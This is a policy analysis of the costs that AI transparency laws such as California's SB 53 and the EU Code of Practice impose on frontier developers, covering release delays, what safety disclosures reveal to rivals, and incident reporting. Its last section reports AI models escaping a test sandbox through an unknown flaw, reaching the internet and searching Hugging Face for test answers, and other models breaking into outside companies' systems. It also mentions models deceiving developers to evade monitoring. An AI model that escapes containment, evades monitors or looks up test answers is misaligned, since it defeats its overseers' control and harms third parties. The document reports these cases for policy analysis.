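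The EU Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets earlier deadlines. A signatory must approve its safety framework internally two weeks before a launch and within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model above the threshold. A company that already has a framework in place has met both deadlines before it starts preparing its next launch.

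The Code requires the model report by the day of release. A signatory can send the full report up to 15 business days (three weeks) late if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report has to justify releasing the model and describe anything about it that changes the wider risk picture, such as a much more efficient training technique. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) accordingly describes the report as due at release or shortly afterwards.

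The grace period covers only the paperwork, so the company must still finish its full risk assessment before release. The rule for upgrades is stricter. If a company deliberately changes a model so much that its earlier safety justification no longer holds, it must complete a new assessment and update the report before the changed version goes on the market. This rule matters most to companies that improve their models every few weeks.

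### Testing time and writing time

Most of the work before a release is testing, which developers mostly did before the laws existed. SB 53 requires no particular test, so it can lengthen the schedule only through writing and checking disclosures, and the checking probably adds more time. The statute forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a system card that a safety team used to post when it was ready may now wait for a lawyer's review. The lawyer also has to approve any redactions, because the company must describe and justify them in the published version. Much of this can happen while engineers are still working on the model, although the last test results arrive late. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which should keep lawyers from spending weeks checking every sentence.

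The Code could also add testing time. As Kodama and Chen point out, it recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. Those four weeks delay the release only if the company's other preparation, such as staff trials and setting up servers, takes less time. If that preparation takes five weeks, the evaluation can run alongside it and adds no delay. If it takes two weeks, the evaluation adds two more. A testing period that causes no delay today could therefore cause one as developers get faster at everything else.

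The Code lets a developer skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, such a model can't raise materially different risks and can be only slightly more capable than the older one. Minor upgrades should pass this test, so the four weeks apply mainly to models that advance the frontier, where a developer has the most to lose from being late.

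### One-off and accumulating delays

No developer seems to have published how many days the laws add to a release. Seven days is a reasonable guess to use as an example, though probably a high one for SB 53 alone. Suppose a developer releases a model every 90 days. The effect of a seven-day delay depends on whether work on the next model continues while the lawyers finish.

| Release | Planned day | Training continues meanwhile | Each delay holds up the next model |
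| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 90 | 97 (7 late) | 97 (7 late) |
| Second | 180 | 187 (7 late) | 194 (14 late) |
| Third | 270 | 277 (7 late) | 291 (21 late) |
| Fourth | 360 | 367 (7 late) | 388 (28 late) |

If a developer releases four models a year and delays each one by seven days, the effect on its schedule depends on whether training of the next model continues during the delay. If training continues, every release is seven days later than it would have been. If each delay also holds up the next model, the developer falls behind by at most 28 days after one year and 56 after two.

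The actual delay to the fourth release is almost certainly much closer to seven days. Training of the next model continues while staff edit a system card, and the company's researchers can already use the finished model, since SB 53 doesn't make them wait for publication. Delay accumulates only where the system card and the next model need the same people, or where the next model depends on feedback from users of the last one. If a fifth of each seven-day delay carried over to the next model, the fourth release would be about 11 days late.

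Even a one-off shift costs money at every release. Anthropic's revenue of about $67 billion a year comes to $1.3 billion a week. If a new model raised sales by 10 percent, a week's delay would cost about $130 million, and four such delays would cost about $515 million. The most expensive compliance program in the previous section cost $6 million. The 10 percent is a guess, and a company without enough chips to serve new customers would lose less. But at 1 percent, four delays would still cost over $50 million. If the laws delay releases, the delays would cost developers far more than the paperwork.

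### Late releases in Europe

The best evidence on whether regulation delays models comes from Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, compares the release dates of 375 language models from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Eleven percent of the models reached the EU later than the United States or never, and 7 percent reached the UK later or never. Of these 68 cases, GovAI tentatively attributes 56 mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

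The regulation was mainly data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video had more trouble than text models. Meta had the worst record, with about 26 percent of its releases late or missing in the EU. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases.

That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. Figueiredo (2026) reports that the researchers warned enforcement could create new barriers. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models before release. If it does so often, these evaluations could delay European launches more than any report would.

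Companies themselves blame a wider range of laws. Depending on the product, they most often cite data protection, the AI Act or the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms, according to Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*. The individual cases are seldom clear:

- Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached Europeans as a web app 71 days after Americans got it, at a time when it was the highest-ranked model in the world. European software developers could build on it from the first day.
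- OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk to ChatGPT, raised a question under the AI Act itself. CEPA, a think tank on European policy, explains that the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and nobody was sure whether that covered a model able to hear emotion in a voice.
- Fortune (2025) described Europeans using VPNs, which hide a user's location, to reach OpenAI's video generator Sora. It blamed regulatory barriers in general.

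Only the voice case involves the AI Act, and the doubt there concerned a ban on certain uses, not publishing a framework or reporting to the EU.

Developers may also blame regulation for delays partly as a tactic. Prović, who works at the EU's AI Office and so has a stake in the matter, mentions developers' threats to delay European launches as a way of fighting regulation. GovAI relied on public sources, and a company that was late for its own reasons had little incentive to say so. However, Věra Jourová, the commissioner who led the work on the EU's data protection law, acknowledged to CEPA that new technology might arrive "one, two months, half a year later than somewhere else" and defended the delay as worthwhile in order to be sure.

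The 11 percent figure should not be applied to SB 53, because data protection law can make a model unlawful to offer, which forces the company to retrain it, change it or stay out of the market. A disclosure law requires a document about a model that the company may release anyway. The European record is more useful as evidence about legal uncertainty. Late and missing releases became rarer over time, and one explanation the researchers offer is that regulators had clarified how the law applied. If that is right, delays from the Code should be worst in its first years of enforcement and then shrink.

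GovAI's method also can't detect a delay that affects both Europe and the United States, because it measures only how far Europe lags behind. If SB 53 made every American company release its models a week later in both places, the study wouldn't record that delay. It would also miss the delay if a company that preferred a single worldwide launch held back its American release until its European paperwork was ready.

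In the first five months of 2026, every model that the four companies released to the public in the United States reached the EU and the UK on time. The exceptions were models that companies gave only to selected organisations, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at hacking. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency received Mythos 5 three months after the first selected partners. American export controls had also led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and the publicly available Fable. GovAI's researchers think US security concerns may now keep more frontier AI out of Europe than regulation does.

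### The pace of releases in 2026

Developers have released models quickly since SB 53 took effect. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. The average gap between releases was a little over two weeks, so if each release had delayed the next by seven days, the delays would account for nearly half of that gap. Google's teams far more likely worked on these models side by side, in which case any delay pushed the schedule back only once.

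A fast pace of releases doesn't rule out a delay. Without the law, each of the four models might have come out a week earlier, with the same intervals between them. It is also uncertain whether all four needed the heavier kind of report, since a smaller model may fall below California's threshold. The Gemini releases are good evidence against the claim that transparency duties would force developers into long gaps between models, but they are very weak evidence about a delay of a few days.

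### Delays that developers chose

Developers have chosen to delay work for much longer than seven days. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, and alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

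OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

| Delay | Length | What it held up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed disclosure delay, one-off | 7 days | Each release |
| OpenAI's pause | 11 days | Training and evaluation of its strongest models |
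| Assumed disclosure delay, accumulating for a year | 28 days | Each release and the model after it |
| Anthropic's postponement | At least 42 days | Pretraining of its next model |

Anthropic's delay is six times the assumed disclosure delay, and it affects training, where lost time is harder to recover. Both companies evidently thought a temporary pause was acceptable. That doesn't prove that a mandated one-week delay is harmless, because a company that chooses its own pause can pick a convenient moment and use it for security work it wanted to do.

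In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used a model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 percent of the delay. One likely reason the postponement is so short is that Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay, which gives it better ideas to use when training starts. The estimate doesn't measure Anthropic's lost sales or the ground it loses to OpenAI, either of which could be larger.

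At the same ratio, a seven-day delay would postpone new capabilities by 8 to 12 hours. That estimate is probably too high for a delay that affects only the release, because training continues in the meantime. But the ratio could be too low for a law that binds every large American developer, because the law would also delay OpenAI and Google, which carry on when only Anthropic waits.

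## What safety disclosures reveal to rivals

Safety disclosures can delay a release, which loses the developer sales whether or not anyone reads them. The information in them harms the developer only if a rival reads it, learns something new, and can act on it before the rival would have found out anyway. Most of what the safety laws make public doesn't meet all three conditions. The main exception is information about how developers use AI in their own research.

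### How a document can help a rival

If one developer finds a way to make its models much better at long programming tasks, a published document about the stronger model could help a rival in four ways.

A safety disclosure could show a rival that a result is possible without revealing how to achieve it. Suppose the rival could try to match the result for $100 million, and success would be worth $300 million. If it estimates a 25 percent chance of success, the attempt is worth $75 million on average, less than it costs, so the rival spends its money elsewhere. After seeing a published test score, it might raise its estimate to about 70 percent. The attempt is then worth $210 million on average, and the rival goes ahead.

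The document could also help a rival choose which techniques to test. If there are ten plausible techniques, only one works, and each takes a month to test, the rival will need five and a half months on average to find it. A remark that the gains came from training on simulated office work might leave only three candidates, which would take two months on average.

A disclosure could also reveal a method in enough detail for a rival to repeat it, which would save the rival the whole search for that method and some of the engineering. Research papers often include this much detail, but safety documents rarely do.

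Finally, a rival could learn from the document how far ahead the stronger developer is. This gives the rival no technical knowledge, but a company that discovers it is eight months behind may change its plans (see the section on racing).

How much a developer loses from a disclosure depends on when the rival would have learned the information anyway. If the rival would have learned it from a new recruit in the fifth month but reads it in a disclosure in the second, the developer loses three months of its head start.

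### What safety documents contain

| Contents | How they could help a rival | Who sees them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation scores | Show what is possible and how far ahead the developer is | SB 53: public summary of results on catastrophic risk. EU Code: fuller results, to the AI Office |
| Risk thresholds | Hint at what the developer expects its models to do soon | Public under SB 53 |
| Safeguards | Reveal ways to make a model safer, and may help attackers | General description public under SB 53 |
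| Training compute | Shows how much spending pays and how far ahead the developer is | AI Office, on request; SB 53 doesn't ask for it |
| Training data | Points to where effort pays and can reveal the method | Public summaries under the EU's AI Act and a separate California law |
| Use of models in the developer's own research | Can help in all four ways, depending on the detail | Confidential risk summaries to regulators; only the general approach is public |

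SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose their data or computation, the two things that would probably help a competitor most in building a stronger model. California covers training data in a separate law, AB 2013, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes alongside the EU's similar requirement. If summaries of training data weaken developers' competitive position, that harm comes from those rules and would remain if California repealed SB 53.

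Companies advertise most of their evaluation scores, and on release day anyone can pay for access to a model and run the tests. Outsiders have more trouble reproducing tests of dangerous abilities, such as those that need biologists to judge the answers, and they can't test unreleased models. A rival might learn something new from a company's scores in those two cases.

A rival that copies a better filter for bioweapon questions saves some money but doesn't get a more capable model. The bigger worry about disclosing safeguards is that attackers will read about them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, distinguish training a model to behave well from running safeguards that catch particular violations. They think describing the training generally exposes no weakness, but details of a monitoring system could show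 an attacker, or a misbehaving model, how to get around it.

### One model as an example

Anthropic published a lot about Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Claude Mythos, in the model's system card and elsewhere, so the model is a useful case. Charnock and colleagues cite four of these disclosures.

| What Anthropic disclosed | What a rival could learn | Does SB 53 require it in public? |
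| --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed benchmark results and a significant leap in hacking ability | That such a leap is possible, and how far ahead Anthropic is | Partly: a summary of catastrophic risk results |
| An average fourfold gain in productivity among its own staff | That large gains are possible, and how far ahead Anthropic is | No |
| Wide internal use of the model late in its own development | That using a model this way is worth the effort | No |
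| A 24-hour period of stress tests before wide internal use | A safety method | Only the general approach to internal risks |

Of the items on the list, only the stress tests are a method. Adopting the same 24-hour window would not make a competitor's models more capable. Disclosing the late use of Mythos in its own development also revealed little, since OpenAI had already disclosed that its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases.

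The productivity figure is more interesting, because a rival that believed it might well move more of its computing power to internal research. But staff may misjudge their own productivity, so the rival would have to decide how far to trust the figure. METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

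Anthropic disclosed most of the hacking results voluntarily. SB 53 would have required a summary of them, because the statute lists a cyberattack without human oversight as one way a model could cause a catastrophe. But rivals would have learned less from a brief summary than they did from Anthropic's announcement. Companies have commercial reasons to publish impressive results, so a system card usually contains much more than the law requires.

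### Redaction and confidential filing

Under SB 53, a developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. For example, a company that cuts two paragraphs on how it would detect theft of its model weights could write "details of security monitoring, removed to protect cybersecurity" and keep the original.

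The statute doesn't require anyone to approve redactions beforehand. The developer decides what its rivals see, though under the five-year rule the attorney general would have an original to compare in a later investigation. A cautious company has an incentive to redact too much, which would protect it from rivals but reduce the law's benefit to the public.

SB 53 asks only for summaries, so a developer can often leave out details without marking a redaction. For example, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic hadn't published, including its own suites of AI research tests and its internal monitoring for signs of faster progress.

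SB 53 gives extra protection to the most sensitive subject, the risks of models that developers use internally. An earlier version would have made developers publish their assessments of these risks. In response to opponents, lawmakers instead had developers send quarterly summaries to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries, incident reports and whistleblower reports are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, which normally lets anyone request state documents.

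From January 2027 the office must also send the legislature an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined and trade secrets left out. But the law covers so few companies that a well-informed reader may be able to guess which company had which incident.

In Europe, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, and must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it. Exceptions include disclosures that EU trade secrets law permits, for instance to expose wrongdoing in the public interest. Signatories of the Code may also cut commercially sensitive information from any summary they publish.

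### What the protections miss

Rivals can learn something even from documents that contain no secrets. Large frontier developers have to publish changes to their safety frameworks, so a competitor can compare the versions. If a developer adds a threshold for models that can do the work of its own researchers, a competitor could reasonably infer that the developer expects to reach it fairly soon. The developer can redact details from the section on that threshold, but it can't easily hide that the section exists.

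Hackers also target the offices that hold the confidential files. In 2016 they broke into EDGAR, the system through which companies file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and obtained earnings announcements before their release. The commission later charged a group of traders with making at least $4.1 million from them. Like the documents at issue here, the stolen announcements were ones that companies had given a regulator because they were legally required to.

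From 2028, when the Illinois framework duties apply, three state agencies and the EU's AI Office will hold frontier developers' files. If each of these four offices has a 2 percent chance of a serious breach in any year, the chance that at least one is breached is about 8 percent a year. The 2 percent figure is a guess, but each additional office increases the risk, even if it asks for a document that the developer has already written for another agency.

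The damage from a breach would depend on what the office holds. A thief who got into California's files would find short summaries of risk assessments, with no model weights, source code or training data. The AI Office would be a more tempting target because it receives unredacted frameworks and full model reports. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code requires a model report to describe how the developer has used the model, including to develop other models. But a thief who could break into either office would gain far more by breaking into the developer, if the developer's security were no better.

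The California Report argues that developers can disclose sensitive commercial information to the government with little risk to their trade secrets, provided that the government can show good information security. Nobody has published evidence on whether the state offices meet that condition, and New York's office was only recently created.

### The companies' case in Europe

AI companies made their most detailed argument about trade secrets in February 2025, while experts were still drafting the EU Code. Their papers are public because Germany requires lobbyists to deposit such documents in a register. The entry *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025) lists two papers filed by Google's German subsidiary: a two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* and a seven-page *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*.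 The second is a joint paper on behalf of several unnamed model providers and is marked "confidential" on every page. Microsoft's German subsidiary filed a third paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, according to the entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025).

In the joint paper, the companies list what they regard as trade secrets: a model's parameter count, the ways its architecture departs from standard practice, and information about each stage of training. They would rather give a size range than an exact count, and they want to describe data only in general terms. They argue that publishing data center locations would create security risks. They say the testing process and results are both likely to include trade secrets, and they propose replacing the full description of testing with a general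 statement about any tests they ran.

The companies also objected to what outside evaluators would see. The second draft would have given evaluators access to a model's inner workings, which the companies called a "red line". They wanted evaluators to use only the interface that paying customers use. An evaluator who studies one developer's model and then a competitor's could carry knowledge between them, even without meaning to.

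The objections are more convincing for architecture and the stages of training, which are methods that could save a rival months of search. Test results are harder to defend as secrets, because these companies publish pages of them whenever a model does well. There is a narrower case for protecting private tests a company built itself, since they show which abilities the company thinks matter, and a rival could train its models on the questions.

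Microsoft and the joint paper's signatories describe the architecture and training items in almost identical words, so their papers probably share a draft and shouldn't count as independent evidence. None of the three papers gives an example of a rival that gained from a regulatory disclosure.

Most of the complaints also concern documentation covered by the Code's transparency chapter rather than its safety chapter. American state laws don't require parameter counts or architecture descriptions. The overlap with SB 53 is mainly in test results and safeguards, which the law requires developers to summarize.

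The final Code satisfied some critics. BSA (2025), a trade association for software companies including Microsoft, welcomed the improvements, particularly on trade secrets. According to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*, Google announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign, in a blog post that criticised the Code's effect on European competitiveness. In that post, Google still warned of "requirements that expose trade secrets". It evidently judged the risk worth taking, though refusing would have brought more requests for information from the Commission.

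### The California Report's reply

The California Report accepts that transparency can conflict with trade secrets, security and innovation. But it argues that the AI industry hasn't yet reached the Pareto frontier, the point where more of one means less of another. A company that hasn't reached it can disclose more without giving up any of the other three.

The report's test for trade secrets is whether competitors already know the information, in which case a developer can publish it at "minimal, if any, cost to competitive advantage". The report applies a similar test to security, under which developers can describe a risk in general terms if other models have already shown it, but should tell those who can fix a specific vulnerability before telling the public. It adds that companies already produce much of the information for their own use.

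The test is sensible but hard to apply, because a developer doesn't know exactly what its competitors know. A lawyer deciding whether a paragraph is safe to publish will probably say no if in doubt.

The word "competitors" also covers companies that know different amounts, which matters for the argument about China. Suppose that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each discovered that a certain kind of training works, and that a Chinese developer hasn't. If a law made all three publish this, only the Chinese developer would gain from it. The report's test therefore needs to cover the least informed rival that could use the information, which leaves less that a developer can safely publish.

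That doesn't undermine the report's conclusion about the disclosures SB 53 requires. A DeepSeek engineer who reads that an American company tests whether its models will help make bioweapons, and blocks such requests, learns nothing about how to train a better model.

### What developers withhold

What companies withhold when they have a choice is another clue to which information is valuable. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about how they build, test and distribute their main model. The companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the economic effects of that use. They were more open about evaluations of capabilities and risks, although they often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests.

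A company can answer a question in the index without revealing much. When asked how it acquires data, Google said it uses most of the industry's methods and listed web documents, code, images, audio and video. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* records a score of zero for this answer because Google didn't say which methods it uses.

The pattern fits the idea that disclosing safety information does developers little competitive harm. The companies guarded the inputs that a rival would need and disclosed more about the risk tests that the laws cover. But competition isn't the only reason for secrecy. Authors and publishers have sued several developers over training data, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case, so a lawyer would advise silence on data even if no rival could use it. Developers may also withhold figures on energy and water use because they are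 embarrassing, even if they aren't trade secrets.

Companies disclose less about how they reduce risks than about the risks themselves. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which the California Report cites, they averaged 47 percent on questions about risks and 31 percent on questions about how they reduce them, about the same as the 32 percent for the sources of their data. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they reduce catastrophic risks, so the law probably gives rivals the most new information in that area.

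Average scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Part of the drop may be because Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the questions, but some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. If companies were becoming more secretive before SB 53 took effect, comparing the law's requirements with what they disclosed in 2024 understates the burden it added.

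IBM's score of 95 is weak evidence that frontier developers could disclose almost everything without harm, because IBM mostly sells to businesses that want to know what they are buying, and it isn't racing to build the most capable model. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be very open.

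### The sensitive subject: AI in the developer's own research

Charnock and colleagues considered what developers should disclose about models they use internally, and the risks of disclosing it. They think details of how a company divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy, or alert competitors to a new training run well before the model's release. Descriptions of how staff use the models could expose the company's working methods or give rivals new ideas. They think disclosing internal rules and oversight mainly risks embarrassment.

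They favor disclosure, and they have a remedy for most of these problems. Developers could publish general summaries, delay the sensitive parts, express compute as a relative figure, and give the rest to regulators or to outside evaluators who sign confidentiality agreements. Four disclosures seem to them to offer a lot for little risk:

- which kinds of bad behavior the company monitors for, and how it would respond
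- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones
- what safeguards are in place
- what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews

A rival could learn something from the last of these about how far a company has automated its research. If one company reported that its experts reviewed every change and another reported one in ten, a third might conclude that it could safely cut its own reviews. Charnock and colleagues accept that some figures, such as the share of compute going to internal research, could make rivals speed up. Their paper argues about what might happen and does not measure leaks or the cost of reporting.

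Developers' dealings with METR provide some evidence of what they regard as too valuable to publish. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), by June 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all let METR use their most capable internal models and see non-public information, such as how their own staff used the models. Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's review (2026) covers the redactions in the public version. SB 53 doesn't require any outsider to look at what a developer has removed.

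In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

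Anthropic agreed to the assessment and let METR see the evidence, so it had little reason to claim secrecy for something METR would recognise as trivial. But the redaction also spared Anthropic some scrutiny, because readers can't check how strong the hidden evidence was. METR found in a separate review that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Competitive harm was a convenient reason for Anthropic to give, though it may also have been the true one.

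Rivals also learn from the published part that Anthropic may be improving twice as fast as before with AI's help. They therefore know that such a gain is possible and roughly how far along Anthropic is. Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion but withheld the evidence, presumably because it thinks rivals would learn much more from the details.

No transparency law required Anthropic to publish any of this, and METR's assessment was voluntary. If lawmakers moved the confidential summaries of internal use into the public documents, as the earlier version of SB 53 would have done, developers would face a conflict between disclosing information and protecting their lead. The more detailed the disclosures, the more serious the conflict would be. Rivals would learn almost nothing from an assurance that the company had assessed the risk and found it low, but they could use a chart showing which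 research tasks AI had sped up, and by how much, to decide where to invest.

### How rivals learn without safety documents

The easiest way to learn about a competitor's model is to use it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but hid the raw reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way, with a paper describing how it was trained. Outsiders cannot tell how much DeepSeek owed to o1's example. OpenAI had already shown publicly that the approach worked when it sold o1, and no disclosure law was involved.

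Rivals can also gain capability from a developer's products through distillation, in which they send a large number of questions to a stronger model and train their own model on the answers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. Distillation can transfer some of the capability itself, whereas a safety report only describes it. Looking for suspicious accounts would therefore protect a developer's lead better than removing paragraphs from its safety framework.

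Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge of methods with them, including the experiments that failed, which companies seldom publish. California makes this easier by refusing to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, reportedly offering some candidates packages worth tens of millions of dollars or more. Meta was paying partly for talent and partly for what the researchers knew, which it couldn't get from freely available system cards.

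Some rivals get trade secrets by theft. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems, to benefit companies in China. Ding took material about chips and the software that links thousands of them together, neither of which SB 53 requires developers to describe.

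Companies also disclose a lot voluntarily. They publish research papers because scientists want credit for their work and because papers attract recruits. Developers of open-weight models release the trained parameters for anyone to download. Rivals can then study and modify the whole model, which is much more than any transparency report would allow.

It would be hard to prove that a rival gained from a mandated safety disclosure, because rivals have so many other sources of information. A convincing case would need to show that a distinctive technique appeared only in a compulsory document, and that a competitor then adopted it sooner than independent discovery would explain. There doesn't seem to be any documented case of this kind.

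The absence of a known case of a rival benefiting from safety disclosures is less reassuring for Europe than for California. SB 53 has been in force for 11 months, and anyone can read what developers have published under it. Industry groups that want the law repealed have a strong motive to find and publicise an example. In Europe the model reports are confidential, so a leak from the AI Office might go unnoticed for years, and the company that benefited wouldn't announce it.

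## Incident reports and the cost of bad news

An incident report can hurt a developer even if it contains nothing a rival could copy, because customers, courts and regulators react to bad news. SB 53 limits that harm by requiring reports of very few events and keeping those reports confidential. When AI models broke into outside companies' systems in the summer of 2026, California officials concluded that the best-known case fell outside the law's narrow definition of a reportable incident.

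### What a developer has to report

SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection sets out in its analysis of the bill:

- Someone gets at a frontier model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
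- A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior.

Deception is the only category of incident that developers must report even if it causes no harm. Stealing the weights of the country's most capable model would not count as a critical safety incident if nobody was hurt. An earlier version of the bill covered more incidents, but lawmakers responded to opponents by limiting some categories to events that result in harm.

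The EU Code covers more and sets a deadline for each kind of harm, as Kodama and Chen explain.

| Rules | Event | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York and Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
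| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The theft in the example would be due in Brussels within five days.

A report under California's law must include four items, according to the statute's text as reproduced by Counsel Stack: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. That could fit on one page, and the developer can amend it later. The 24-hour disclosure goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police. Reports under the Code are much more detailed and include the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures. The developer must also send an update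 at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Members of the public can also file reports through the state's confidential portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes. A company hacked by an AI model could therefore file its own report. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

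### What confidentiality removes

Suppose a developer discovers that one of its models has been misleading the software that monitors it during ordinary internal work. The developer decides that this counts as a reportable incident and files a report.

If the report were public, a bank about to buy access to the model might choose a competitor, and attackers would learn about the gap in the monitoring, possibly before the developer had closed it. Confidential filing mostly avoids both problems, since outsiders will see at most the anonymized yearly summary, probably months later.

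Confidentiality gives less protection against lawsuits. The developer has to explain in writing why the incident qualifies, and if someone was injured, that explanation comes close to admitting that its model caused the injury. A plaintiff couldn't get the document through a records request but could still ask a court to order the developer to hand it over.

Confidentiality doesn't protect a developer from regulators, because they read the reports. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may also pass a report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, but they can still decide to share it.

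A foreign rival that files no reports avoids that scrutiny. Its advantage would be much larger if reports were public, because a customer comparing the two suppliers would see a list of failures for the American developer and none for the rival. The confidentiality rule matters most because it prevents this comparison, which leaves the American developer with a small disadvantage.

### The break-ins of 2026

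In July 2026 Hugging Face revealed that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. OpenAI then found that its models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability in an isolated environment, with the usual safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the models found an unknown flaw in the one internal service that connected them to the outside, moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached the internet, and searched Hugging Face for the answers to the test.

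Other cases followed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta confirmed a case to CNN in August, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

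| Developer | What its models did | How the public found out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, then OpenAI identified the cause |
| OpenAI | Hijacked a German website in May | Reuters reported it months later |
| Anthropic | Broke into outside systems in four cases | Anthropic disclosed them |
| Meta | Entered another company's system | Meta confirmed it |
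| Google | Entered three companies' systems | Google confirmed it |

California did not require a report on the OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta cases, according to Mission Local, the San Francisco news site that published Pho's article. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". There doesn't seem to be an official statement about Google's case, but nobody has reported any deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses from it either.

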